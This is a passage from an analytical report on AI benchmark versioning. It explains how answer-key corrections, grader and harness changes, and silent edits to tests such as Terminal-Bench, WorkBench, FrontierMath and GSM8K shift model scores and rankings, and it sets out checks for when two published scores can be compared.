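Correcting a wrong answer key raises a model's score only if the model had given the right answer. Suppose 6% of the keys are wrong, one model answers 95% of items correctly and another answers 40%, and neither ever matches a wrong key. Under the old key they score 89.3% and 37.6%. After the correction they score 95.0% and 40.0%, so the stronger model gains 5.7 points and the weaker one gains 2.4.

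This can look like progress if newer models take the repaired test and older models keep their scores from the original version, which was also the worry about OSWorld's repairs. If the newer models really are better, a chart that mixes scores from the two versions exaggerates the improvement.

Repairs to hard tasks can have the same uneven effect. In Terminal-Bench, where agents work through a computer's command line, 19 of the 28 tasks repaired for version 2.1 were hard. According to *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), such repairs have little effect on the scores of agents that rarely solve hard tasks, and the two weakest agents scored lower on the new version. Some repairs also made tasks stricter, so agents lost credit they had not earned.

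However, strong models do not always gain the most. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) tested 34 image classifiers on the pictures in ImageNet, a standard image benchmark, that had a wrong but correctable label. NASNet ranked first under the original labels but 29th under the corrected ones, while ResNet-18 went from last to first. This may be because larger models had learned the labellers' systematic mistakes. These pictures made up only about 3% of the test, and correcting them left the overall ranking essentially unchanged.

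Two models tested on the same version swap places after a revision if the lower-scoring one gains on the other by more than the gap between them. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, measured how far scores shifted when experts' judgements replaced those of paid crowdworkers. The shifts had a standard deviation of 1.9 points, and any two models less than about 4.3 points apart had at least a 5% chance of swapping. The six models in the study kept their order, but Jha calculated that with ten models spread over the same range, there would be an 86% chance of at least one changing rank.

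Even a revision that only raises scores can change a ranking. When Liu regraded τ²-bench's banking results with a corrected grader, no pass became a fail, but one model rose from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

### What a reader can conclude from k and n

If B's lead over A's old score is larger than k/n, B is ahead on the new version too, at least for those two runs. In the worked example, the lead is three points and k/n is six. A's new score could be between 64.0% and 76.0%, so B could be anywhere from nine points ahead to three points behind.

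The limit doubles if both papers used the old version and the reader wants to know how the models would rank on the new one. The two scores can shift in opposite directions, so the gap between them can change by up to 2k/n.

The count k must include every item whose grading changed, even if its text and stored answer did not. In *WorkBench Revisited*, Styles and Miller (2026) changed the wording or answers of 56 of the 690 office tasks in their benchmark, which gives a limit of 8.1 points. Including grading changes raises the count to between 90 and 95 tasks and the limit to 13 or 14 points. GPT-4's score rose by eight points between the versions. Without the grading changes, a rise that large would have required nearly all of the 56 tasks to go from fail to pass.

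If a score moves by more than k/n, either k, the count of revised tasks, is too low or something other than the revision affected the result. Liu found four sets of saved telecom results whose scores fell by 59 to 82 points when they were regraded. The regrading program had misread the files and rebuilt the test without the simulated customer's tools, but it still printed a score.

A reader needs item-level results to calculate the actual shift in a score. If the revision removed items, a list of which items the model got right and wrong is enough. If it corrected the answer key, the reader also needs the model's responses, because a wrong mark under the old key doesn't show whether the response matches the new one. If it reworded or added items, the model has to be run on those items.

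Every benchmark run produces these records, but evaluators routinely discard them after calculating the total, according to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026). The paper introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 items. If the archive holds a model's responses to a benchmark, anyone with the corrected key can count the gains and losses without rerunning the model.

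## Running the same models on the old and new versions

When a revision changes the tasks themselves, measuring its effect requires running the same models on both versions. A few teams have published these comparisons. Others have reported that a correction changed scores but have given only some of the figures.

### Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1

Terminal-Bench gives each agent (a language model and the harness that lets it act) a written instruction, a prepared computer environment, and limits on time, memory and processing power. When the agent stops, a test program checks the result. Every task also has a reference solution that should pass. Before version 2.0 was released, people and language models reviewed the tasks and looked for ways to cheat. Even so, within months of the release, the benchmark had more than 50 open reports of faulty tasks.

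Researchers from Stanford and Cornell then had AI agents go through all 89 tasks, reading the task files, records of earlier runs and users' complaints. The agents proposed repairs and the maintainers decided which to accept. The resulting version 2.1 has 28 repaired tasks. In a later check against that list, the agents flagged 20 of the 28, plus 15 that the maintainers had left alone.

*Benchmarks as Software* sorts the faults into three kinds, and eight of the tasks had two of them:

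- In 16 tasks, the instruction and the test disagreed.
- In 12 tasks, a software package, website or other outside resource had changed since the release, which is drift.
- In 8 tasks, the limits or the setup of the environment could stop even a correct solution from running reliably.

The task query-optimize requires the agent to speed up a database query. In the old version, the test failed any agent that changed the database file at all, but the instruction did not forbid changes. The time limit was also too tight. The revised version states the rule in its instruction and allows more time.

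The team ran 19 agents on both versions, and scores moved by up to 12 points. With 28 of the 89 tasks changed, the bound k/n allows a difference of up to 31 points.

| Task | What the repair changed | Pass rate on 2.0 | Pass rate on 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| polyglot-c-py | Test | 5.0% | 80.0% |
| caffe-cifar-10 | Instruction, environment, test and all limits | 5.0% | 69.2% |
| polyglot-rust-c | Test | 5.0% | 66.7% |
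| torch-tensor-parallelism | Instruction and memory limit | 15.0% | 66.7% |
| sam-cell-seg | Instruction and test | 0.0% | 53.3% |
| query-optimize | Instruction and time limit | 50.0% | 43.3% |
| overfull-hbox | Reference solution | 53.3% | 36.7% |

The top five tasks account for 63% of all the change in pass rates, counting rises and falls alike. Agents had often solved these tasks in valid ways that the old version did not accept. By the same per-task figures, the 28 repairs raised the benchmark's average score by about 4.2 points, of which 3.4 came from those five tasks. The other 23 repairs added about 0.8 points, because their rises totalled more than twice their falls.

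Pass rates fell on ten of the repaired tasks. In overfull-hbox, the old environment no longer built properly, so the test had no correct output to compare against and passed work that the repaired test rejects.

The gains were uneven across agents too. A straight line fitted to the 19 pairs of scores gives:

score on 2.1 = 2.1 + 1.04 × score on 2.0

An agent that scored 60% on the old version would be expected to score about 64.5% on the new one. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, gained over seven points more than expected. The two weakest agents, both below 40% on the old version, scored lower on the new one.

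A task's difficulty can also depend on how maintainers repair it, even when every repair is made in good faith. Z.ai, a Chinese AI company, had earlier released its own corrected copy of version 2.0, with repairs to 11 tasks whose instructions and tests disagreed. Z.ai edited the instructions to state what the tests checked. The makers of version 2.1 repaired the same 11 tasks but more often changed the test to accept any correct solution, because telling an agent what the test checks gives away part of the answer.

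Z.ai also changed the environments of all 89 tasks to run under Claude Code. For example, a missing package had been crashing the agent. According to Z.ai, these changes alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. Comparing only the instructions and tests would not have explained the rise.

The figures for version 2.1 have two weaknesses. The agents did new runs on each version, so the shifts include ordinary variation between runs, and each of the 89 tasks is worth 1.1 points. The auditors also relied partly on leaderboard runs by the same 13 models that the team later tested. A valid solution that none of those models had tried could still fail on version 2.1, so the repairs may suit those models better than later ones.

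The auditing method misses some faults. The team applied it to 34 tasks from Harbor-Index, a collection drawn from 29 other benchmarks, and human reviewers then checked every task. The reviewers confirmed 12 of the 14 tasks that the agents had flagged, but they also found faults that the agents had missed, including a wrong reference answer and a question with two plausible answers. A bridging run therefore measures how much scores differ between two versions of a test, but the newer version may still contain errors.

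### GPT-4's three scores on WorkBench

WorkBench puts an agent in a simulated office with a calendar, an inbox, a customer database and two other sets of records. The grader compares the final records with the correct ones. Styles and Miller released the corrected version in June 2026 and ran GPT-4, the best model in the original paper, the same way on both versions. It completed 49% of the old tasks and 57% of the corrected ones.

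One of the corrected errors affected tasks that ask for a chart of website data since a certain date. The data end on 29 November 2023, but the simulated "today" is 30 November. A model that plotted up to 30 November drew the same chart as the answer key, but the old grader marked it wrong because the saved file had a different end date in its name. The new grader accepts either date.

Another error was in the code that calculated the answer to a task. The task involved finding the person with the fewest overdue tasks, but the code dropped everyone who had none, so its answer could never be someone who was up to date with their work. Styles and Miller reworded the task and recalculated the answer.

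Some of the changes did more than correct answers. The tool for searching the project board used to return at most five results, so an agent could not count each person's tasks. It now returns up to 200. Styles and Miller also rewrote the tool descriptions to make the simulated office's rules clearer. A model reads these descriptions on every task, so the new wording could have affected tasks outside the 90 to 95 that Styles and Miller count as changed. Unless GPT-4 also had the new tools when it ran the old tasks, the eight-point rise measures the effect of the whole update.

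GPT-4 has a third WorkBench score, the 43% that the 2024 paper reported on the old tasks. Styles and Miller do not break down the gap between 43% and 49%, but the change in harness is the most likely cause. In 2024, models wrote their actions as ordinary text, which the harness had to interpret, and many runs failed because the text was in the wrong format. The current harness uses structured tool calls, which remove this kind of failure. A different release of GPT-4 or chance could also account for some of the six points.

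This affects the paper's main finding. The abstract compares GPT-4's 43% with the 98% that Claude Fable 5 reached in 2026, a rise of 55 points. If GPT-4 starts from 57%, the rise is 41 points. That is still a large gain, but the paper says completion on the corrected benchmark "roughly doubled", which overstates a move from 57% to 98%. Styles and Miller warn that scores from 2024 and 2026 are not directly comparable, but they do so in an appendix and not in the abstract.

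### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems, most of which Epoch AI keeps unpublished. The problems range from undergraduate to research level, and the hardest are in a group called Tier 4. Expert mathematicians reviewed each problem when it was written. Epoch AI estimated from second reviews of a random sample that about 1 in 20 problems had errors.

That estimate was far too low. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. People then checked the flagged problems, and Epoch AI released version 2 on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), which has a changelog, the update corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in Tiers 1–3, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4. In total, 147 of the 350 problems (42%) were corrected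 or removed because of errors, leaving 338 in the benchmark.

The first reviewers were experts too, so the jump from 5% to 42% probably reflects better checking. The increase also suggests that a published error rate covers the faults reviewers could find at the time.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that "Model rankings on v2 are similar, but scores are higher across the board." The newsletter doesn't give old and new scores for the same models, or a rank correlation. The top results it lists for the new version are 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, both from Claude Fable 5. In a post reproduced in backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Epoch AI said it had worked out version 2 scores for "a selection of notable models", so the finding of similar rankings applies to those models.

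A blog post by Digital Applied (2026), an agency, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored roughly 35% on the old Tier 4 and about 72.5% on the new one. The source is weak, and the arithmetic is another reason for caution.

Two Tier 4 problems are public and do not count towards the scores. If the same two were public before the update, the private part went from 48 problems to 41. A score of 35% on 48 problems is about 17 right answers. If the model had got every removed problem wrong, and all 12 corrections had turned a wrong mark into a right one, it would then have 29 right answers out of 41, or 70.7%, which is slightly below the reported score.

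The excess more likely came from another difference between the two runs, such as their settings, than from rounding. Rounding could explain it, since 18 right answers at the start would raise the maximum to 73.2%. But the model would still have had to get nearly every corrected problem right, and it had solved only about 60% of the problems that needed no correction. The two results are good evidence that Tier 4 scores rose a lot, but not that the corrections caused a rise of 37 points.

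### DeepSeek-R1 on GSM8K

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025) reports the largest change of rank, on GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. About 5% of the questions were invalid. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, ranked third lowest before the benchmark was revised and second highest afterwards.

The study mainly presents a way to find faulty questions. Truong and colleagues collected the marks of 90 models on 997 GSM8K questions. If a total score measures a single ability, models that get one question right should be more likely to get any other question right. The method calculates how strongly each question's marks agree with those on the other questions. Where the agreement is weak or negative, strong models may be losing marks that weak models get, so a person should check the question. Experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious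 questions in each of nine benchmarks. In the benchmark where the method worked best, 42 of the 50 were faulty.

Truong and colleagues also had a language model review the first 100 GSM8K questions and checked its verdicts by hand. They found about 30 invalid questions, 93% of them because of faulty grading. On a question about the total price of some popsicles and ice cream bars, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", even though the prices in the question had two decimal places.

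Such a fault can affect one model far more than another. A model that always writes prices with two decimals loses a mark on every question about money, while one that drops the zeros loses none. This could explain how DeepSeek-R1 rose so far, but Truong and colleagues do not say whether the revised version had a new grader, fewer questions or both. They describe the change in one sentence of the introduction, without giving any scores or the number of models ranked.

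Without the scores, nobody can tell how large the change was. Many models now get nearly all of GSM8K right. If 20 models are spread evenly over three points, neighbours are less than two questions apart, and a model could climb most of the list by gaining two or three points. The example shows that a revision can greatly change a model's rank, but this may be due more to how close the models' scores were than to the size of the revision.

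Stanford HAI's news item *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) repeats the DeepSeek-R1 example but misstates the error rate. It says the researchers examined thousands of benchmarks and that as many as one in twenty are invalid. In the paper, the 5% refers to questions within GSM8K.

### Test sets in other languages

Developers often build non-English test sets by translating English ones or collecting questions semi-automatically. Both methods introduce errors that someone who doesn't speak the language cannot see. In *Test Set Quality in Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Kranti, Bernier-Colborne and colleagues (2025) checked recent French and Telugu test sets by hand and ran several models on the original and revised versions. In both languages, some results differed by almost 10% between versions. Kranti and colleagues conclude that maintainers should revisit and correct test sets, and possibly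 give them version numbers.

A second bridging run covers MILU, a benchmark in Indian languages. Its revisers released a corrected version, MILU-1.5, and ran models from Google's Gemma family and the Indian company Sarvam on both. According to *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), accuracy in each language shifted in proportion to the number of faults in that language's original questions. People use such benchmarks to find the languages in which a model is weak, so correcting some languages more than others changes that comparison even if every model keeps its rank.

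*Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) found translation errors in the released data for a mathematics test that uses the same problems in each language, and these errors had a large influence on its conclusions. Models had done noticeably worse in French and other languages than in English, and the gap looked like a limitation of the models because it was consistent across them. The method for extracting numbers from responses also needed attention, because languages format numbers differently (French uses a comma where English has a decimal point). Comparing the models' ranks would not have revealed the faulty items, since they lowered all the models' scores together.

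### Whether rankings survive

People who accept that corrections change scores often add that the order of the models stays about the same. There is a good reason to expect this. Suppose that a share f of the answer keys is wrong, that no model ever matches a wrong key, and that each model is as good on the faulty items as on the rest. Then for every model:

old score = (1 − f) × new score

If wrong answer keys lower every model's score by the same proportion, the ranking doesn't change, even if many keys are wrong. For example, if 40% of the keys are wrong, models that would score 80% and 70% with correct keys score 48% and 42%. The better model still leads, but by six points instead of ten, so chance can more easily hide the difference. This would explain why FrontierMath's rankings were similar after the update even though 42% of its problems had contained errors.

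The ranking of models changes when the faults affect some models more than others. GSM8K's grader penalised models that wrote their answers in a particular style. Repairs to hard Terminal-Bench tasks barely raised the scores of agents that could not solve those tasks anyway.

The best numbers for comparing versions come from Terminal-Bench. The rank correlation between agents' results on its old and new versions is 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order. Repeatedly redrawing the set of tasks at random gives a 95% interval of 0.881 to 0.979. No agent moved by more than three places.

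A correlation of 0.958 sounds closer to perfect than it is. For n agents without ties, the formula is:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared changes in place) / (n × (n² − 1))

With 19 agents, a Spearman correlation of 0.958 corresponds to a sum of squared rank changes of about 48. That sum could result from twelve agents each moving two places and seven staying where they were. At the lower end of the interval, the sum is about 136, and a typical move is nearly three places.

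The correlation is also high partly because the list includes weak agents that nobody would expect to overtake strong ones. If the top three agents reversed order and the other 16 kept their ranks, the correlation would still be 0.993, so it is of very little use to a reader who wants to know which model is best.

The version does affect how models with similar scores rank. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code rose three places on Terminal-Bench 2.1. When the team allowed agents up to 32 times the usual time, Z.ai's GLM 5.1 solved eight more tasks on the new version than on the old and overtook GPT-5.4, whose result barely changed. Liu found a similar shift in the regraded τ²-bench results, where one model moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

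So the claim holds for models whose scores are far apart, as long as the faults do not favour one of them, but not for neighbours on a leaderboard, which are usually the models people are choosing between. WorkBench provides no evidence either way, because Styles and Miller report scores on both versions for only one model.

### Announced and silent revisions

All these studies compare a complete set of old scores with a complete set of new ones. A silent revision instead produces a list in which some models were tested on the old version and others on the new one. Such a list may rank models incorrectly even if their order is the same on both versions.

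On Terminal-Bench, a score of 56% on version 2.0 corresponds to about 60.3% on version 2.1, according to the fitted line. An agent at that level tested only on the new version could therefore appear just ahead of a better agent that scored 60% on the old one.

The revisions measured here may also be unrepresentative of silent ones. Their makers had audited whole benchmarks, found many faults and announced the results. A maintainer who silently corrects one key in a thousand can move a score by no more than 0.1 points, which is unlikely to prompt a paper. Researchers who find a large shift also have more reason to publish than those who find none, so the typical silent revision may well be smaller than these.

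Some silent revisions could have larger or more uneven effects, though. A programmer might not think to announce a change to how a grader reads numbers, because it looks like routine code maintenance, but such a change can raise one model's score and leave another's unchanged. Several people usually review each repair in an announced audit, while a silent edit may have had no reviewer. A maintainer with an interest in some model's score could then choose which faults to fix.

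Researchers could measure how some undisclosed revisions affect scores in the same way, by recovering the old files from a public edit history and running a few current models on both versions.

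## Deciding whether two published scores can be compared

Few benchmarks have had a bridging run, so a reader with two papers usually has to judge from the details they give. The first step is to settle what the scores are meant to compare. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, point out that agent benchmark scores can be used to answer different questions. Two models have to run in the same harness to show which is better, while a comparison of two complete products can let each model keep its own harness, prompts and memory, as long as the tasks, the grader and the outside limits match.

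On this account, two scores are directly comparable only if their evaluations were designed to answer the same question, included the same components in the system under test, and ran under compatible conditions. Scores reported under the same benchmark name may fail any of these requirements.

Readers should also note the date they read each score. In September 2026 OpenAI changed figures in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra after publishing it. According to Fortune (2026), one score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% within three hours and was 83% the next day.

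### Five checks

For each mismatch between two runs, the reader can compare the scores anyway, compare them with a stated margin, or not compare them. The margin is the most that the mismatch could have changed the gap between the scores.

| What to check | Compare | Compare with a stated margin | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items and answer key | The files match | The number of changed items is known, or someone has published a bridging run | Nobody can say how many items changed |
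| Subset | Both runs used the same items | One run left out a known number of items | The runs used different splits, or the overlap is unknown |
| Grader | Both runs used the same code or the same dated model | Someone has marked the same responses with both graders | The grader changed and nobody has compared the two |
| Harness and limits | The software, tools, time and computing budget match | Someone has run similar models both ways on this benchmark | One run had tools or a budget that the other lacked, and nobody has measured the effect |
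| Model settings | The release, reasoning level and number of attempts are known and match | A known number of requests failed | One name covers different releases |

If one paper used the old version of the items or the key and the other used the new one, the margin is k/n. Developers often don't report k. A footnote in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) says the Humanity's Last Exam scores differ slightly from the company's earlier figures because those came from "a former version of HLE". The footnote warns readers not to mix the two sets of scores, but it identifies neither version, so nobody can calculate a margin from it.

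When a bridging run exists, Zhu and colleagues suggest presenting the two versions as one linked series if all scores shifted by about the same amount and the rankings stayed the same. Otherwise, they recommend treating the versions as separate tests. By that standard, scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1 belong in separate lists, because the repairs helped some agents much more than others.

If a paper gives the number of tasks it left out, readers can calculate the range of possible scores on the full test. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks, but OpenAI left out 23 that did not run reliably on its systems. GPT-5 scored 74.9% on the other 477. On the full set it would have scored 71.5% if it had failed all 23, and about 76% if it had solved them all. A model that scored 74% on all 500 tasks could therefore be ahead of GPT-5 or behind it. This uncertainty does not affect GPT-5's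 lead over o3, which scored 69.1%, because OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) states that all its runs used the same 477 tasks.

Scores on different splits of a benchmark are harder to compare because the splits may differ in difficulty or in who has seen the answers. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 42% of the Tier 1–3 problems whose solutions Epoch AI withheld from OpenAI and 52% of the rest. In Tier 4, where Epoch AI withheld some problems entirely, it solved 55% of the withheld problems and 25% of the rest. Neither difference was statistically significant, so even gaps this large could be due to chance.

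When a benchmark's grader changes, the saved responses need to be regraded. In January 2026, Epoch AI found faults in two FrontierMath Tier 4 problems. One fault was in the grader, so Epoch AI could regrade old answers. The other was in a problem's wording, so it had to run models again, but it reran only those that had scored over 10%. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, two of them solved the corrected problem. Because Epoch AI did not rerun weaker models, a reader comparing a weak model with a strong one should allow a margin of one problem in 48, or 2.1 points.

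Some scores on MultiChallenge, a test of long conversations, cannot be compared directly because different models graded them. OpenAI replaced the default grader, GPT-4o, with o3-mini because GPT-4o often graded responses incorrectly. OpenAI's GPT-5 announcements give no scores from the old grader. Readers can use the announced scores to compare OpenAI's models with one another, but not with a model that GPT-4o graded, unless another source gives scores from both graders.

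Checking the harness includes checking which tools each model could use. OpenAI warned that GPT-5's results on AIME, a mathematics competition, should not be compared directly with those of other models if GPT-5 had tools and they did not.

Failed requests are part of the last check. An early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10% on FrontierMath, but 21 of the 290 problems counted as wrong because the connection to the model kept failing. If it had solved all 21, it would have scored about 17%. That seven-point uncertainty may still allow a comparison with a much stronger model. But when ARC Prize, a foundation that runs reasoning benchmarks, tested o3 at its highest setting, the model returned answers to only 37 of 100 tasks. It got 82% of those right, so its score on the full set could have been anywhere from about 30% to 93%. ARC Prize left the result off the leaderboard, partly because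 the tasks that finished first tended to be the ones the model got right (*Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI*, 2025).

Margins from separate mismatches add up. If a model leads by six points, and a revision could account for two of them and failed requests for three, the model still leads by at least one point before sampling error. The harness margin is less reliable than the others because it comes from measurements on particular models, and another model may gain more or less from the same change.

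If the comparison fails at any step, the scores do not support the claim that one model is better than the other. They may still support a narrower claim, for example that one company's complete system solved more tasks than another's.

### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o3 in December 2024. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, said in a livestream that other models scored below 2% on FrontierMath and that o3 got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning it used a lot of computing power while answering. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Epoch AI published its own result of about 10% on 18 April. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had also funded the benchmark, so the gap raised questions about the company's openness.

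The two scores can't be compared directly because OpenAI reported what an internal version could do with very large resources, while Epoch AI tested the model that customers could use. The five checks still show how much of the gap each cause could explain.

#### Items and subset

Epoch AI identifies the two problem sets by date. The December set had 180 problems and the April set had 290. A score of 25% on the December set is 45 correct answers. If the April set included all 180 old problems and the December model would have solved none of the other 110, the model would have scored 45/290, or 15.5%, on the April set. The change of problems could then account for at most 9.5 points of the 15-point gap, and at least 5.5 points must have another cause.

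This calculation assumes that Epoch AI kept all 180 problems unchanged, but Epoch AI does not say so on its page. Ten of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 are public, so 290 count towards the score. Even if all ten came from the old set and o3 had solved every one, it would still have had 35 right answers, or 12.1%. The change of problems could explain the whole gap only if about 16 of the 45 problems that o3 solved in December had been dropped or altered.

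The added problems may also explain none of the difference between the scores. If they were as hard for o3 as the old ones, adding them would have left its score at 25%. If they were easier, adding them would have raised the score, and the other causes must have lowered it by more than 15 points.

#### Grader

FrontierMath answers are often whole numbers or formulas that a program can check, so graders have less room to disagree than they would over essays. But OpenAI ran its own evaluation, and its grader may have marked a few answers differently from another evaluator's.

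#### Harness and limits

Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness or more computing power. Epoch's own limit on tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) was probably tight. In November 2025 it raised the limit tenfold, to 1,000,000, because more and more models were exceeding it, so the April run probably allowed 100,000.

The best evidence comes from OpenAI's own December results, which included a lower score for o3 that matched Epoch AI's figure, according to a news report republished by BusinessGhana. If both December scores came from the same model and the same problems, the way OpenAI ran the model changed its score by about 15 points, which is as large as the whole discrepancy.

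#### Model release

OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the preview. On the same hidden set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, the preview scored 76% with limited computing power and 88% with more, while the released model scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium. A new release can therefore score much lower on an unchanged test. But this drop may not show how much scores would change on FrontierMath, because OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset and gave the released model less computing power.

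OpenAI published another FrontierMath score for o3 in August 2025:

| Date | Who ran the test | Model | Problems | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | OpenAI | Preview, with very high computing power | 180 | Over 25% |
| December 2024 | OpenAI | Preview, settings not given | Presumably 180 | About 10% |
| April 2025 | Epoch AI | Released o3 | 290 | About 10% |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | Released o3, high reasoning setting, Python tool | Not given | 15.8% |

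Readers can't tell from the August score of 15.8% which problems OpenAI used. A single run on 290 or 180 problems couldn't produce that score. The nearest possible scores are 15.5% and 15.9% on 290 problems, and 15.6% and 16.1% on 180. OpenAI probably averaged several runs or used another subset. The six-point difference from Epoch AI's result could therefore come from the problems, the harness, the budget or the reasoning setting.

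The change of problems is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the two o3 scores on FrontierMath, and the published figures are not enough to tell whether it explains any of it. OpenAI could settle this by publishing which of the 180 problems o3 solved in December. Even then, neither score could be compared with a current one, because Epoch AI has replaced that version of FrontierMath.

### When the harness matters more than the version

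If computing power can move a score by 15 points, as in the o3 case, a few corrected benchmark answers may seem hardly worth tracking.

In a review of benchmarking practice, Epoch AI reported that changing the harness on SWE-bench Verified changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The way an evaluator connects to a model can matter even more. The AI company MiniMax reported a 23-point difference between scores obtained through its own interface and the standard one on tau-bench, a customer-service test.

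On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex harness than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's own harness. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap was 30 points. When the researchers allowed up to 32 times the usual time, most of GPT-5.4's gap disappeared and GPT-5.4 mini's shrank to five points. *Benchmarks as Software* concludes that the harnesses differed mainly in speed. More than half of all failed attempts on version 2.1 ran out of time. By comparison, the repairs that produced version 2.1 changed no agent's score by more than 12 points.

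The objection is weaker for simple question-and-answer tests. Epoch AI tried several prompts and randomness settings with OpenAI's gpt-oss model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but repeated runs with the same setup varied about as much. Developers' own scores on this benchmark also match independent ones. On a test like this, a corrected answer key could be the largest difference between two papers' evaluations.

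Even for agents, a smaller version effect still matters when the harness effect is large. Suppose model A leads model B by five points, but a faster harness added three points to A's score and a revision of the test added another three. A still leads by two points after correcting for either one alone, but B leads by one after correcting for both. Epoch AI's review likewise found that many differences seem unimportant in isolation but can add up to a large one.

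Other people can also investigate a known difference in harness. The Terminal-Bench researchers could show that time explained most of the 20-point gap because they knew both harnesses and the time limit, and because both runs used the same version of the tasks. If someone had quietly edited the tasks between the runs, the researchers could not have separated the edit's effect from the harness's.

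Papers often omit the evaluation harness as well as the benchmark version, and a reader cannot correct for either omission. The reader can see that the harness is missing and ask the authors about it, but a missing version is harder to notice because the benchmark's name looks like a complete description. Asking about the version may not help, since authors who downloaded a benchmark that was revised without notice may not know which version they ran.

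### Changes that nobody edited in

Two laboratories can run identical benchmark files and still give their models different tests. A frozen dataset keeps the items and stored answers the same, but the websites and software that affect a model's responses can still change, as can a grading model that runs on another company's servers.

BrowseComp asks models to find obscure facts on the live web. Zhu and colleagues note that its results depend on the search service and on what is online at the time. A standard search tool does not solve this, because the same query can return different pages on another day. The answers may also leak, since an agent can sometimes find the original dataset or a site that has copied its questions. Evaluators therefore keep a list of blocked sites and have to update it continually. A later run may be easier because an answer has appeared online, or harder because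 the list has grown. OSWorld's live-data tasks have a similar problem.

Updates to software packages cause drift even in tasks that don't use the web. When the Terminal-Bench researchers used cheap AI models to look for drifted tasks, the models often flagged different ones, so the researchers relied on rerunning each task's reference solution. If a solution that used to pass now fails, something in the environment has probably changed. A pass is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because an update that makes a task easier will not break the solution.

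The model under test can change in a similar way. Identical model weights can give different outputs on different serving software, and in a long task one different step can alter everything after it. Epoch AI found that companies hosting open models served the new GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the older Qwen3, and that such faults tend to disappear over time. An evaluation in a model's first week may therefore give a lower score than the same evaluation a month later. In another case, a host never received the evaluator's chosen reasoning setting, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three reasoning levels.

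Changing the grading model can change a score even when the responses stay the same. *ROSE* (Pei, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader for database queries that a model writes from questions in ordinary language. The grader was tested with different underlying models on 585 queries that experts had already marked. It agreed with the experts on 91.8% of the queries (537) when it used OpenAI's o3 and on 84.6% (495) when it used DeepSeek-R1, so the two versions must have disagreed with each other on at least 42 queries. If every disagreement went the same way, the score would change by at least seven points.

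A provider that updates a model without changing its name could cause the same kind of shift without telling the benchmark's maintainers. Pei and colleagues therefore label each score with the grading model's name and release month, and old scores keep their labels when the grader changes. Some benchmarks, including tau-bench, also use a second model to play the customer. Updating that model changes what the agent responds to, much as rewording the items would.

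Maintainers can prevent some of this by freezing more than the dataset. BrowseComp-Plus replaces the live web with a fixed collection of documents, so every model searches the same material, but it doesn't measure how well a model searches the current web. For a test that must use the live web, the safest comparison is between models that the same people ran over the same few days, with the same blocked sites and the same grader. A score from six months earlier comes from different conditions, even if every file still has the same hash.

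## Whether a silent benchmark edit misleads readers as a silent article edit does

When a journal silently replaces a figure, the article's claim rests on different evidence from before. When a maintainer silently corrects an answer key, the papers that report scores on the benchmark stay exactly as they were, but readers can no longer safely compare their numbers with later ones. The two cases differ on five points:

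| | Silently altered article | Silently altered benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The evidence or claims in one article | The test behind the scores in many papers |
| Whom it misleads | People who read or cited the earlier version | Anyone who compares scores from before and after the edit |
| Where the original survives | In downloaded copies and perhaps a publisher's archive | Often in a public edit history, but not if the test set is private |
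| Who should give notice | The publisher | The maintainers, who have no control over the papers that report scores |
| Possible motives for silence | Avoiding a retraction, a delisting or embarrassment | Saving work, or avoiding embarrassment over faulty items |

Aquarius and colleagues describe two harms to journal readers. People who relied on the old version of an article probably never learn of the change, and everyone else is left unsure whether any given article has been altered. The second harm applies equally to benchmarks. Once readers know that some maintainers edit tests silently, they have reason to doubt even comparisons on tests that have not changed.

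The original version of a benchmark is often easier to recover than that of an article, because a public repository automatically keeps old versions of its files. But the reader has to know which version to recover. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) found that none of the agent benchmarks it examined fully disclosed its harness, mainly because they identified their environments by repository tags. Maintainers can move these labels to different files, so someone who follows the same tag a year later may download a different environment.

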